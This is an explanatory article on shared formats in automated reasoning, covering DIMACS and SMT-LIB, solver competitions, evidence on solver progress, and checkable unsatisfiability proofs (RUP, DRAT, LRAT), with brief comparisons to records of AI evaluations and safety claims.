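# Standard machine-readable formats for AI safety claims, and what shared formats did for automated reasoning

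## What is a shared format, and how does SMT-LIB work?

A machine-readable format is an agreed way of writing something down, precise enough that any program that follows it can read what another program wrote. Automated reasoning, the branch of computer science that builds programs to settle logical questions, began adopting such formats in the early 1990s. Large public collections of problems, yearly competitions and answers that outsiders can check developed around them. Researchers and official bodies now propose similar formats for properties of neural networks, results of tests on AI models, and claims that an AI system is safe enough to use. Whether the earlier success is a good guide to these proposals depends on what the earlier formats specified.

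A solver is a program that takes a logical problem and reports whether anything satisfies it. In the simplest case, SAT (short for satisfiability), the problem is whether a formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. For example, "(x or y or not z) and (not y or z)" is true when x is true and y is false, whatever z is. Three variables have only eight possible settings, so anyone can try them all. With a thousand variables, the number of settings is 302 digits long, so trying them all is infeasible.

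Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is the same question for formulas that also contain numbers, arrays, strings and other data. "Modulo theories" means that the symbols for these data keep a fixed meaning, so a solver can't make a formula true by treating a plus sign as something other than addition. SMT solvers are used mostly by other programs. For instance, a software verification tool turns the question "can this index run past the end of the array?" into a formula and passes it to a solver.

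### What the format fixes

A format for such problems has to settle their syntax, their meaning and the form of the answer. DIMACS, the format that SAT solvers use, shows how little that can take. Varisat's *DIMACS CNF*, a manual page for one such solver, has the formula above in three lines:

```
p cnf 3 2
1 2 -3 0
-2 3 0
```

The top line gives the number of variables and the number of clauses. A clause is a group of alternatives joined by "or", and every clause must hold. Below the top line, each number stands for a variable, a minus sign negates it, and a zero ends the clause. The SAT Competition (2003) rules add a few restrictions, such as forbidding a clause from containing both a variable and its negation. This is nearly the whole format, and it needs no separate definition of meaning because everyone agrees on what "and", "or" and "not" do to true and false.

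A shared format was harder to agree on for SMT. The organisers of SMT-COMP, the yearly competition between SMT solvers, explained that the richer setting leaves tools room to differ on whether terms have types, or on whether a function must have a value for every input. In some cases it was unclear how to translate one tool's language into another's. For example, −7 divided by 2 is −3 if a tool rounds towards zero, as some programmers would expect, but −4 if it rounds down. The same formula can therefore be satisfiable under one convention and unsatisfiable under the other.

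SMT-LIB, the common language for SMT solvers, settles such questions in its *theories*, documents that define the symbols for one kind of data. In *Ints*, the theory of the integers (Tinelli, 2010), a remainder is never negative, so the answer is −4, with remainder 1. A January 2026 update added exponentiation. It defines 0 to the power 0 as 1, and it defines 2 to the power −1 as 0 because the true value is not an integer. SMT-LIB also has theories for real numbers, arrays, floating-point numbers, text strings and bit vectors, the fixed-length rows of zeros and ones that processors work on.

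These definitions are in English. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026), the reference document for the language, requires a machine-readable form only for a theory's list of types and functions, and leaves the meaning to careful prose. Programmers, not solvers, therefore read the definition of integer division, and they build the solver to match it. This works because the prose refers to mathematical objects that two competent readers will interpret the same way. A format for AI claims could copy all of SMT-LIB's syntax and still use terms that competent readers interpret differently.

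In SMT-LIB, a *logic* combines one or more theories with a limit on the formulas that a file may contain. The limit is useful because specialised methods run much faster on narrow classes of formula, and because some problems that a program can always decide, such as some involving arrays, become undecidable once quantifiers ("for every", "there exists") are allowed. The names of logics are strings of abbreviations. QF_LIA, for example, stands for quantifier-free linear integer arithmetic. *Logics*, SMT-LIB's official catalogue, describes the naming scheme as "admittedly idiosyncratic".

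The solver prints `sat` if it has found a model, meaning values and functions that make everything in the file true. It prints `unsat` if it has established that no model exists, and `unknown` if the search ended without a result, perhaps because memory ran out or because its methods do not cover the problem. After `sat` a user can request the model, and after `unsat` a proof, though solvers need not support either request. Barrett and colleagues prescribe the form of a model in some detail, but they allow a proof to be any bracketed expression, so a common proof format had to come from elsewhere.

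### A small file, line by line

Weber's *Scrambling and Descrambling SMT-LIB Benchmarks* is about disguising competition problems so that entrants cannot look up the answers. It includes an example short enough to solve by hand, with an unknown integer x and an unknown function f.

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(set-logic UFNIA)` | The file may use integer arithmetic, including products of variables (NIA), functions that no theory defines (UF), and quantifiers |
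| `(set-info :status unsat)` | A note of the expected answer, with no logical effect |
| `(declare-fun f (Int Int) Int)` | f takes two integers and gives one integer |
| `(declare-fun x () Int)` | x takes no input and gives an integer, so it is simply an unknown integer |
| `(assert (forall ((y Int)) (< (f y y) y)))` | For every integer y, f(y, y) is less than y |
| `(assert (> x 0))` | x is positive |
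| `(assert (> (f x x) (* 2 x)))` | f(x, x) is greater than 2x |
| `(check-sat)` | Decide whether all the assertions can hold together |
| `(exit)` | Stop |

Operators come before their arguments, as in the programming language LISP. Barrett and colleagues chose this syntax because programs parse it easily, and they gave human convenience lower priority. The label UFNIA, which allows nonlinear arithmetic, is slightly broader than necessary here, since 2x multiplies a variable only by a constant and so counts as linear.

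The assertion about every integer y also applies when y is x, so f(x, x) < x. The last assertion requires f(x, x) > 2x. Together these give 2x < f(x, x) < x, so 2x < x, and subtracting x from both sides gives x < 0. But the file also requires x to be positive, so no integer x and function f satisfy all the assertions, and the answer is `unsat`.

Without the line that makes x positive, the answer changes. If f(a, b) = a − 1 and x = −2, then f(y, y) = y − 1 is always less than y, and f(−2, −2) = −3 is greater than −4, so the solver can print `sat` and return this f and x as its model. No f works for x = −1, because f(−1, −1) would have to be an integer strictly between −2 and −1, and there is none. Over the real numbers, f(−1, −1) could be −1.5, so which values satisfy the same inequalities depends on the theory.

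People prove a statement with a solver by checking whether its negation can be true, since a statement holds in every case exactly when its negation holds in none. Suppose someone wants to know whether f(x, x) is always at most 2x when x is positive and f(y, y) is always less than y. Weber's file asserts the two premises and the negation of the conclusion, and the solver checks whether all three can be true together. The answer `unsat` means that the law holds for every function and every positive integer, which is infinitely many cases. Had the answer been `sat`, the model would have been a counterexample, a concrete f and x for which the law fails. In software verification, the premises describe the program and the negated conclusion describes the bug.

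The method guards against errors of reasoning, but not against a formula that fails to express what its author meant. Barrett and colleagues give an example. The current version of SMT-LIB lets a user assert something about every data type at once, such as that each type has exactly one element. If the user puts "not" in front of that assertion, SMT-LIB's rules take it to mean that *every* type has more than one element, rather than that *some* type does, as one would expect. Refuting the negated formula therefore doesn't prove the original statement, even though the syntax is valid.

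### From DIMACS to SMT-LIB

The early formats were meant to let researchers compare programs. Järvisalo, Le Berre and colleagues date the first SAT competition to 1992, in Paderborn, and the second to a 1993 "challenge" at DIMACS, a research centre for discrete mathematics and theoretical computer science based at Rutgers University. The format is named after the centre. DIMACS's draft, *Satisfiability Suggested Format* (1993), was meant to make testing and comparing algorithms easier by providing a common testbed. The unsigned draft invited comments and warned that it was not yet official, but the format became the standard input for SAT solvers.

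Theorem proving, where programs search for proofs in richer logics, got its own problem library, TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), and, from 1996, a contest called CASC. SMT-LIB followed in 2003, and its founders hoped it would do for SMT what TPTP had done for theorem proving.

A new format is of little use until the people who write solvers support it, and each of them already has a private format that works. The idea of using a competition to encourage adoption came out of discussions at a workshop in 2004. The founders of SMT-COMP expected a competition to bring problems into the library and give solver developers a reason to support SMT-LIB, since the contest problems would be in that format. The first contest, in 2005, used 1,360 problems, and the organisers later wrote that it had confirmed their expectations about adoption. They were not neutral, but SMT-LIB clearly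 was adopted. The great majority of current SMT solvers accept it, and Weber calls it the de facto standard for solver input and credits the competition with a large part in that. It is harder to tell whether competitions also made the solvers better.

### Who looks after it

Clark Barrett at Stanford, Pascal Fontaine at Liège and Cesare Tinelli at Iowa write the standard. International working groups of developers and users helped shape Version 2.0, and the draft of Version 2.7 went out to a mailing list for comment. Version 2.7, the current version, first appeared in February 2025 and was last revised on 27 March 2026. It is fully backward-compatible with 2.6, so files written for 2.6 still work.

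Version 3 will be a larger change, based on a higher-order logic, in which functions can take other functions as inputs. One motive, according to a preliminary proposal (SMT-LIB, 2021), is that most theories could then be defined formally, in the same language as the problems, instead of in English. In March 2026 Barrett and colleagues still described Version 3 as upcoming.

In *Exploring the SMT-LIB Benchmark Library*, Schurr, Bobot and colleagues count 495,180 benchmarks (problem files for comparing solvers) in the library's 2025 release. Of these, 450,472 contain a single question and 44,708 contain several, including one with 2,630,828. Most of the files come from real applications such as software verification tools. TPTP, whose policy is to curate carefully and admit fewer problems, had 26,264 in the release used for the comparison.

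Anyone can contribute. The contributor proposes the files on GitHub, the code-hosting site, where automatic scripts check them, and then a maintainer looks them over. SMT-LIB (2026), the current set of instructions, requires each file to open with a header that gives:

- the version of SMT-LIB and the logic;
- the source, including who generated the file, when, with what tool and for what application;
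- the licence;
- a category, which is "crafted" for problems made by hand, "random" for randomly generated ones and "industrial" for everything else;
- the status, meaning the correct answer, or `unknown` if the contributor does not have it.

Weber's little file, with only a logic and a status, would not get in.

The maintainers generally do not run the competition, but the competition's needs have shaped the collection. Until now, maintainers have removed commands that the competition does not use, such as the request for a model. *Call for Benchmarks 2026* (Schurr, 2026) asks users whether the library should start keeping these commands, because a file without them may no longer reflect what the original application did.

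Competition *results* have been stored less consistently than problems. The organisers published them as web pages in 2005 and 2006, then through an online platform that has since closed, then in two different table layouts, and since 2018 in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The results for 2007 to 2012 became publicly unavailable after a server migration, and Schurr and colleagues recovered them from a backup. To link old results to current problem files, they matched by file name, then by family, then by logic, and discarded any that were still ambiguous. They lost 11 per cent of the 2014 results this way, partly because maintainers had since removed duplicate files. The field had an excellent format for problems, but it held competitions for 13 years before it settled on one for recording each solver's answers, which is the kind of record people want to share in AI testing.

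### Three senses of "checkable"

People who call a result checkable may mean quite different things by it, and SMT-LIB has separate machinery for each.

They may mean that the record is *well-formed*, meaning that it follows the rules of its format. For SMT-LIB, a program named Dolmen tests this by parsing the file and checking the types, which catches errors such as adding a number to a truth value. A well-formed file can still be wrong. If the status line in Weber's example were changed from `unsat` to `sat`, the file would still be well-formed, but its status would be incorrect.

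They may mean that the result is *repeatable*, so that another party can run the same test and get the same result within stated error. Even solver results are not automatically repeatable. Many solvers make random choices and may by default use a different random seed on each run. A time limit in seconds also makes the answer depend on the hardware, because a fast machine may print `unsat` where a slow one runs out of time and prints `unknown`. SMT-LIB therefore has one option that fixes the seed and another that limits effort in units that don't depend on the clock. With both set, a solver that supports them must give the same answer every time, but only on the same machine. That answer can still be wrong, since a bug may produce the same mistake on every run.

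The strongest meaning is that a *certificate* proves the answer. A certificate is data supplied with an answer that lets a simple, separate program confirm it. For `sat`, the model can often serve as the certificate, since the program can substitute its values and compute the result. For `unsat`, the certificate is a proof, which for Weber's file would be the short argument about 2x and x, in steps small enough for a program to follow. Whoever has the certificate no longer needs to trust the solver. SMTInterpol (2026), an entrant in that year's competition, checks its own proofs and models before it reports a result, except for `sat` answers to problems with quantifiers. Those answers are awkward to check. In the variant of Weber's example without the positive x, one subtraction confirms that f(−2, −2) is greater than −4, but confirming that y − 1 is less than y for *every* integer y takes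 a proof, though an easy one.

### What one might write down about an AI system

An *exact property* of a neural network is the closest match to Weber's file. For example, a network that classifies pictures of road signs might have the property that it still outputs "stop" for every picture within 1 per cent of a given one at each pixel. A trained network is a very large arithmetic function, so one can assert its definition, that the picture lies within the limit, and that the output is something other than "stop", then run a solver. An `unsat` result proves the property, and a `sat` result comes with a picture that violates it. In principle, such a statement can be checkable in all three senses, provided the arithmetic in the formula matches the arithmetic of the network in use.

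An evaluation tests an AI model's behaviour or abilities and yields a score or finding. The *record of an evaluation* might state that a certain version of a language model, with certain prompts and settings, answered 812 of 1,000 chemistry questions correctly. A program can confirm that the record is well-formed, and another laboratory can try to repeat the run if it can get the same model and questions. A certificate is harder to imagine. Signed logs might establish that the run took place and produced that score, but no such data would prove how the model will do on the next thousand questions, let alone whether it understands chemistry.

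A *safety claim* states that a given AI system, in a given setting, stays within a stated limit of harm or risk, and its argument gives the reasons for believing this. For example, the claim might be that a chatbot, with its present filters, gives a novice no material help in making a biological weapon. A file could have fields for the system, the setting, the limit and the evidence, and a program could check that none is empty. But no theory defines "material help" the way *Ints* defines division, and two competent readers may disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient. Parts of the argument can still be exact. Whether the overall claim follows from five narrower claims, for instance, is a question of logic, even if each of the five rests on somebody's judgement.

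## Did shared formats and competitions make solvers better?

There is good evidence that solvers improved a great deal between the early 1990s and the early 2020s. The evidence that shared formats and competitions caused the improvement is weaker, mainly because there is no similar field without them to compare against.

### Old winners on one machine

Competition results from different years are hard to compare because the problems change every year and the hardware every few years. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by running 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022, mostly past winners, on the same machines. Each solver had up to 5,000 seconds per problem on 2,000 problems from the competitions of 2002, 2011 and 2019 to 2022. The project was a reply to two prominent researchers, Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, who had argued in talks that SAT solving had seen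 no major performance breakthrough for nearly two decades.

Newer solvers generally solved more problems on all six sets, though the 2016 winner did worse than the 2013 winner on the 2002 problems. Most years brought little progress, with larger jumps every three to five years. One jump came around 2006, when winning solvers began to simplify the formula before searching. A later jump is harder to date because it appears with the 2016 winner on the older sets and with the 2019 winner on the newest.

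Developers tune their solvers on past competition problems, so the 2022 winner had an advantage on the 2021 set. Laurent Simon, a founder of the current series of competitions, had also suggested that recent competitions select problems in a way that favours recent solvers. The older sets are a fair answer to both objections, since the same progress appears on the 2011 problems, and few developers in 2022 can have been tuning for the 2002 set. A reviewer also worried that all four authors enter the competition or help to run it. Biere also wrote several of the winning solvers. The authors concede the conflict of interest, but they have published the solvers, patches and logs, so anyone can repeat the runs.

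One of the two sceptics had already published results pointing to the same conclusion. In *Assessing Progress in SAT Solvers Through the Lens of Incremental SAT*, Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) ran several generations of solvers on 1,550 competition problems from 2017 to 2020. The 2008 version of MiniSat, a small and widely copied solver, solved 603. The 2016 winner solved 813, the 2019 winner 896, and the 2020 runner-up 980.

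The last of these steps came mostly from adding a local search, which starts from a complete guess and repairs it bit by bit. It helped only with satisfiable problems, where the number solved rose from 484 to 585. The runner-up solved 395 unsatisfiable problems, down slightly from 412 the year before. The step was therefore no improvement for people who use a solver to show that a program has no bug, since they hope for `unsat`.

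*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) includes a smaller rerun of 15 solvers from 2016 to 2020 on the 400 problems of the 2020 competition. The best solvers barely changed up to 2018, then improved a lot in 2019 and 2020, which again looks like long flat stretches with jumps between them.

### Better programs or faster computers?

These reruns hold the hardware fixed, so they don't show how much of the improvement that users saw came from faster computers. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared the effects of better solvers and faster hardware. They ran solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer, and solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 Pentium III, allowing 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The old solvers on the new computer solved 71 to 93 problems, and the new solvers on the old computer solved 77 to 106.

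This first version did not check whether the answers were right, and some were wrong. Biere and colleagues call the experiment "bogus". They give the example of an unsatisfiable problem that the old solver zChaff reported as satisfiable within 0.1 seconds, before trying a single value. In an extended version, Fichte and colleagues checked the answers, dropped zChaff and another faulty solver, Grasp, and added two others from 2003.

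| Problems solved, out of 200 | First version | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, 1999 computer | 37–73 | 38–43 |
| Old solvers, 2019 computer | 71–93 | 71–105 |
| New solvers, 1999 computer | 77–106 | 72–105 |
| New solvers, 2019 computer | 188–195 | 184–188 |

In the extended version, the old solvers solved an average of 41 problems on the old computer. Changing only the computer raised this to 91, changing only the solvers raised it to 92, and changing both raised it to 186. So on these problems, two decades of better software helped about as much as two decades of better hardware. Hardware helped more if one counts the problems that at least one solver in the group solved, with 134 for the old solvers on the new computer and 124 for the new solvers on the old computer. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, a later review article, cites the experiment and concludes that "algorithmic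 progress dominates", which is more than these numbers support. The experiment also left out some hardware gains, because it tested only single-core solvers and limited each to 512 MB of memory.

Faster hardware helped a great deal, but only when a solver's method was good enough. Fichte and colleagues also ran solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in the style of several periods. One uses the standard method of the early 1990s, which sets variables one at a time, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It solved 6 problems on the old computer and 6 on the new one. Another uses conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which also works out why each contradiction arose and adds a clause to prevent the same conflict elsewhere in the search. It solved 30 problems on the old computer and 98 on the new one.

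### Twenty years of SMT results

The best long-term record for SMT is the catalogue that Schurr and colleagues built from the problem library and the results of every competition since 2005. It is more informative about the library than about the solvers. It can't be used to rank solvers across years, because the organisers changed the competition hardware five times and kept changing the selection of problems.

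*The SMT Competition 2015–2018* (Weber, Conchon and colleagues, 2019) reports that the library grew from 1,352 problems in 2005 to 347,011 in 2018. It now has almost half a million. Schurr and colleagues list 355 problems for 2005 because they count only those in the competition's results. Until 2014, the organisers usually ran only a pseudo-random selection from the library. They give a figure of 1,360 for the first contest, but this is so close to the size of the library that it almost certainly counts the problems they selected from, not the ones they ran.

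Relatively few problems in the library remain unsolved, which may partly reflect what people submit. Schurr and colleagues suspect that contributors hold back hard problems because they can't tell whether a problem is interesting or merely too big. New files show no trend towards larger sizes, though sizes vary a lot from year to year.

In some logics, the problems may no longer distinguish between solvers. Schurr and colleagues compared solvers by the time each took on each problem, using a measure that ignores overall speed-ups, so a faster competition machine doesn't make a solver look different. In QF_FP, the logic for floating-point arithmetic without quantifiers, the solvers' patterns of solving times differ widely, and a new method visibly changed Bitwuzla's pattern in a single year. In UF, which has quantifiers and undefined functions but no arithmetic, the patterns are similar and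 hardly change. Either these solvers all use similar techniques or the problems have become too easy, but the data don't show which.

The same may be happening with bit-vector problems without quantifiers. In SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_BV logic in the Single Query Track* (2025), the best solver answered 10,523 of 10,703 problems, so even a much better solver could answer only 180 more.

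### What formats and contests may have changed

A shared format could speed up progress in several ways. If every solver reads the same files, comparing two of them takes little more than computer time. The museum's curators, for example, had to alter the 1992 winner to read DIMACS before they could compare it with other solvers. A company that publishes its hard problems can get many research groups to work on them, and those groups can see from a yearly ranking whose ideas are worth copying. Users can also swap one solver for another without rewriting the software around it.

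The history fits this account only partly. The most important advance was CDCL, and industrial problems helped to establish it. Bounded model checking, which looks for errors that a system can reach within a fixed number of steps, produced formulas with tens of thousands of variables. According to *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, CDCL solvers handled these up to a hundred times faster than any other approach. But the first CDCL solver dates from 1996, and the yearly competitions began only in 2002, when 4 of the 19 entrants used CDCL. The competitions may well have helped CDCL spread, but they started too late to have produced it.

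Later techniques spread through the competitions. The solver that won by a large margin in 2005 combined MiniSat with a separate program that simplified the formula first, and many later winners did the same. The 2022 winner builds on the 2021 winner, which builds on the 2020 winner. Such copying depends on access to the source code as well as on a common format, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Many early solvers were closed-source until strict entry rules and the success of MiniSat, which was free and easy to read, changed that.

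The most direct evidence that competitions made solvers better is that they exposed bugs. After SMT-COMP began to use problems with no known answer, two otherwise reliable solvers sometimes disagreed, and the organisers informed the developers. This happened on 79 problems in 2016, one in 2017 and none in 2018. Weber and colleagues report that the developers found and fixed bugs in every case. The competition could expose these bugs because the answers were exact. If one solver prints `sat` and another prints `unsat` for the same file, at least one of them is wrong. By contrast, two laboratories can get different scores for the same language model without either having made a mistake.

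Competition rules can also reward the wrong thing. Until 2015 SMT-COMP used only problems with a known answer, which in practice meant problems that some existing solver had solved. That year it left out 30,717 problems for this reason. Critics complained that the rule rewarded imitation of existing solvers over innovation. Since 2017 unsolved problems have counted towards the main track's ranking.

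*SAT Race 2015*, a report on that year's contest, calls the competitions one of the important driving forces of progress in SAT solving. Many people in the field agree, but this is an assertion, and no comparison exists that could test it. Linear programming is the nearest candidate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites work on linear and integer programming solvers that also found large improvements between about 2001 and 2020, chiefly in how many previously intractable problems became solvable. But that field has long had its own shared file formats and test collections, so it doesn't show what happens without them. Formats and competitions probably helped good ideas spread and bugs disappear, but nobody can say how much slower today's solvers would be without them.

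### Better at what?

In the main track of the SAT Competition, a solver receives one formula, answers and stops. Many applications instead use incremental solving, in which another program calls the solver repeatedly on slightly different formulas and the solver keeps what it has learned between calls. Kochemazov and colleagues adapted the 2020 runner-up for this use and put it, along with two older solvers, inside tools for two common tasks. One is MaxSAT, which means satisfying as many clauses as possible when they can't all hold. The other is reducing a contradictory formula to a core that stops being contradictory if any clause is removed.

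| Problems solved | MiniSat (2008) | Glucose (2013) | Adapted runner-up (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems, one call each | 603 | 666 | 978 |
| MaxSAT, first configuration of the tool RC2 | 779 | 790 | 741 |
| MaxSAT, second configuration of RC2 | 768 | 826 | 695 |
| MaxSAT, linear search | 312 | 317 | 312 |
| Contradictory cores | 890 | 933 | 893 |

The newest solver beats MiniSat by more than 60 per cent on competition problems, but it has almost no advantage in the other rows and does clearly worse in two of them. Much of the drop comes from local search, which had helped it solve at least 80 more competition problems. Even with local search switched off, no version of the newer solver beat Glucose by more than ten problems in any of the four incremental tests.

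These results are limited because Kochemazov and colleagues did not redesign the newer techniques for repeated calls and tested only two tasks. Biere and colleagues point to a third task, finding the variables that have the same value in every solution, where the newer solver CaDiCaL beats MiniSat by a large margin. They also describe a study in which Dutertre tested SAT solvers from 2019 on bit-vector problems from SMT. The newer solvers improved on MiniSat, but the one that had come second in the SAT competition finished seventh.

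Most entrants in the MaxSAT contests of 2018 to 2020 still relied on the SAT solvers MiniSat or Glucose, or a close relative. Some developers may not want to replace a part that works, but many recent winners of SAT competitions also lack an interface for repeated calls. The DIMACS format may be partly responsible. Each file holds a single formula, which makes one-shot contests easy to organise, and developers then optimise for those contests. The SAT competition organisers added an incremental track in 2015 to test repeated calls, but it attracts fewer entrants, and Kochemazov and colleagues found most of its 2020 problems too simple to tell solvers apart.

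### The lost results

A server migration took about 83,000 SMT-COMP results from 2007 to 2012 out of public view. Schurr and colleagues could match all but 4 per cent of the recovered results to problems in the current library. SMT-LIB's website now displays some of them again, including the answers and running times of individual solvers in 2007 and 2010. StarExec, the platform that ran the competition from 2014, has since closed. In 2019, Weber and colleagues were still directing readers there for the competition's solvers and problems.

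SAT researchers had similar trouble. Fichte and colleagues compare the search for 20-year-old data and source code to "digging through a burnt library". They could not find the problems from the 1992 competition. The author of one important solver, siege, had retired, and its source code seems to be lost. A surviving copy of another, BerkMin, would not run on a recent Linux. By contrast, the 241 problems from the DIMACS challenge of 1992–93 are still online. Glucose could read all but one and solved 225.

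A simple, public text format can keep files readable for decades, but someone still has to look after them. Records of AI evaluations will need the same care, because files need upkeep whether or not the answers they record are exact. Schurr and colleagues now plan to deposit a new version of their catalogue every year in Zenodo, a public research repository. Their whole archive takes up only about 1.5 gigabytes when compressed, so the cost of storage is very unlikely to have been the obstacle.

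## How did solver answers become checkable by people who do not trust the solver?

A table of old competition results shows what each solver answered, but not whether the answer was right. A `sat` answer to a SAT problem has never been hard to check, because it comes with a model that a short program can test in time proportional to the size of the formula. An `unsat` answer used to come with nothing to check. Anyone who doubted it could run a second solver, but solvers often share code and so may share a bug.

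People had good reason to doubt solvers' answers. *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Parallel SAT Solver Portfolios with Clause Sharing and Inprocessing* (Philipp, 2016) reports that five solvers in the 2007 SAT competition and three in the 2009 competition returned wrong results, even though their developers had tested them intensively. A wrong `unsat` is more dangerous than a wrong `sat` because it can hide a bug in a program.

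One way to make a solver's answers trustworthy is to prove the solver correct. Researchers have built such solvers, but Philipp describes them as significantly slower than the best ordinary ones. The other way is to require a certificate with every answer, without changing the solver. A certificate supports the answer regardless of what produced it, unlike an attestation, which is only a signed statement that a given computation took place.

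### A proof in four lines

SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014), a page of instructions for that year's entrants, explains the idea with a formula of four variables and eight clauses. Each clause appears below without its closing zero, next to the combination of values that it rules out:

| No. | Clause | Combination ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `1 2 -3` | 1 false, 2 false, 3 true |
| 2 | `-1 -2 3` | 1 true, 2 true, 3 false |
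| 3 | `2 3 -4` | 2 false, 3 false, 4 true |
| 4 | `-2 -3 4` | 2 true, 3 true, 4 false |
| 5 | `1 3 4` | 1 false, 3 false, 4 false |
| 6 | `-1 -3 -4` | 1 true, 3 true, 4 true |
| 7 | `-1 2 4` | 1 true, 2 false, 4 false |
| 8 | `1 -2 -4` | 1 false, 2 true, 4 true |

Four variables have 16 possible settings, and each of these clauses rules out two of them, one for each value of the variable it leaves out. Together they rule out all 16, so the formula is unsatisfiable, and it would become satisfiable if any one clause were missing. The proof doesn't list the 16 settings. It consists of four more clauses:

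```
1 2 0
1 0
2 0
0
```

The last line, with nothing before the zero, is the empty clause, which no setting of the variables can satisfy. A checker goes through the lines in order, confirms that each clause follows from the clauses it already has, and adds it to the formula. If the empty clause follows, the original formula has no solution.

To confirm a clause, the checker assumes that the clause is false and looks for a contradiction by *unit propagation*, the rule that if all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. For the first line, "1 or 2", the checker sets variables 1 and 2 to false. The clause `1 2 -3` then forces 3 to be false, and `1 3 4` forces 4 to be true. Every alternative in `2 3 -4` is now false, which is a contradiction, so at least one of 1 and 2 must be true. The checker confirms the other lines the same way, using earlier lines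 for each.

| Line | Assumption | Forced values | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| `1 2 0` | 1 false, 2 false | 3 false, 4 true | `2 3 -4` |
| `1 0` | 1 false | 2 true (from line one), 4 false, 3 true | `-2 -3 4` |
| `2 0` | 2 false | 1 true (from line two), 4 true, 3 false | `2 3 -4` |
| `0` | none | 1 true, 2 true, 3 true, 4 true | `-1 -3 -4` |

This test is called reverse unit propagation, or RUP. Each test is quick because the checker never has to guess a value. Solver writers also have little to add, because the clauses that a CDCL solver learns always pass the test, so the solver can produce a proof by printing each clause as it learns it. For example, a solver that guessed that 1 and 2 were both false would run into the contradiction above and could learn exactly the clause "1 or 2".

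Long proofs are slow to check if the checker must keep every clause. Solvers regularly discard clauses to save memory, and a later version of the format, DRUP, lets them log these deletions on lines that begin with `d`, so the checker can discard the same clauses. In the example, the solver can discard `1 2 -3` once it has `1 2`, because any setting that satisfies the shorter clause also satisfies the longer one.

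### Clauses that do not follow

Some solving techniques add clauses that do not follow from the formula. For instance, if two halves of a problem are mirror images, a solver may add a clause that restricts the search to one of them. This can remove solutions, which is harmless as long as a formula that had a solution still has at least one. Unlike RUP, DRAT can justify such a step, and it was the only format that the organisers accepted in 2014.

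DRAT's extra rule, RAT, concerns one alternative in the new clause, say "x is true". The checker merges the new clause with each existing clause that contains "x is false", leaves out "x is false", and applies the RUP test to the result. If every merged clause passes, the checker accepts the new clause.

The rule is safe because a formula that has a solution still has one after the new clause is added. If a setting satisfies the whole formula but not the new clause, then x is false in that setting. Changing x to true satisfies the new clause and can break only the old clauses that contain "x is false". But the original setting satisfied each merged clause even though every part of the new clause was false, so something else in each of those old clauses must have been true. Changing x does not affect that part, so the changed setting satisfies the old clauses and the new one.

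With this rule, the example needs only three lines, because the proof can start with `1`. That clause fails the RUP check at that point because assuming 1 is false forces no other variable's value. But three clauses contain `-1`, and merging each with `1` gives `1 -2 3`, `1 -3 -4` and `1 2 4`, which all pass the RUP check.

Adding clauses to a formula never invalidates a RUP step, but it can invalidate a RAT step. For example, a solver can always add `1` to a formula in which no clause contains `-1`, but usually not to one that includes the clause `-1`. The `d` lines in a DRAT proof, which delete clauses, therefore affect which steps are valid as well as how long the check takes.

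### Checking the checker

The usual DRAT checker, DRAT-trim, had 1,600 lines of C code when *Two Flavors of DRAT* (Rebola-Pardo and Biere, 2019) described it. It is much smaller than a modern solver but still intricate, because it uses the data structures that make solvers fast. It also works backwards from the empty clause, checking only the steps that the conclusion depends on. A bug in it could let a false proof through.

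The answer was to split the work. The LRAT format gives each clause a number and adds a list of hints that tell the checker which clauses to use, and in what order. With the original clauses numbered 1 to 8 as above, the first line of the example proof becomes:

```
9 1 2 0 1 5 3 0
```

This means that clause 9 is "1 or 2", and that clauses 1, 5 and 3, in that order, lead to the contradiction. An LRAT checker does not need to search, so it can be simple enough for researchers to prove, with a proof assistant, that it accepts a proof only if the formula is unsatisfiable. Rebola-Pardo and Cruz-Filipe's *Complete and Efficient DRAT Proof Checking* describes the resulting division between fast, untrusted checkers and slower, certified ones. The fast program reads the solver's proof and works out the hints, and the certified program checks the result. A bug in the solver or the fast program can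 still cause a correct answer to fail the check, but it can't make the certified program accept a wrong one.

This assurance can require a lot of storage and computing time. A `sat` certificate needs at most one value per variable, but an `unsat` proof can be enormous. The best-known case is the Pythagorean triples problem. However the positive whole numbers are coloured with two colours, some a² + b² = c² has all three numbers in the same colour, and the DRAT proof of this takes up 200 terabytes. For a similar colouring problem, Schur Number Five, *Frying the Egg, Roasting the Chicken* (Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo, 2020) cites just over 14 years of processor time to find the answer and 20.5 years to check it. Better formats will probably not remove the problem entirely, since most complexity theorists expect that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof in any format.

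Ordinary competition problems are more manageable. In 2018, solvers had 5,000 seconds for each problem and checkers had 20,000. In *Certifying Incremental SAT Solving*, Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues (2024) found that hints substantially reduce checking time.

### Proofs become compulsory

The SAT competition had separate tracks for certified `unsat` answers in 2013. Entrants could choose among several formats, and every entrant chose one based on RUP. Since 2016, the main track has required proofs. The organisers can therefore accept an `unsat` answer to a problem that nobody has solved before.

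The requirement favours solvers whose reasoning the format can express. In 2016, Philipp pointed out that the parallel solver Plingeling, which had won gold medals in 2013 and 2014, could not produce DRAT proofs. Plingeling runs several copies of a solver that exchange clauses, and each copy may also add clauses that do not follow from the original formula. One copy's RAT step may be invalid alongside another copy's clauses, so one can't simply merge their logs into a single proof.

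Incremental solving, in which a program asks a series of related questions, was another gap. The program might ask whether a formula has a solution in which x is true, get the answer `unsat`, and then ask about the same formula without that condition. A standard proof ends with the empty clause, which would mean that the formula has no solution at all. Eight years after proofs became compulsory for single formulas, Fazekas and colleagues proposed formats that record each question and certify each answer separately, and they added support for them to four solvers.

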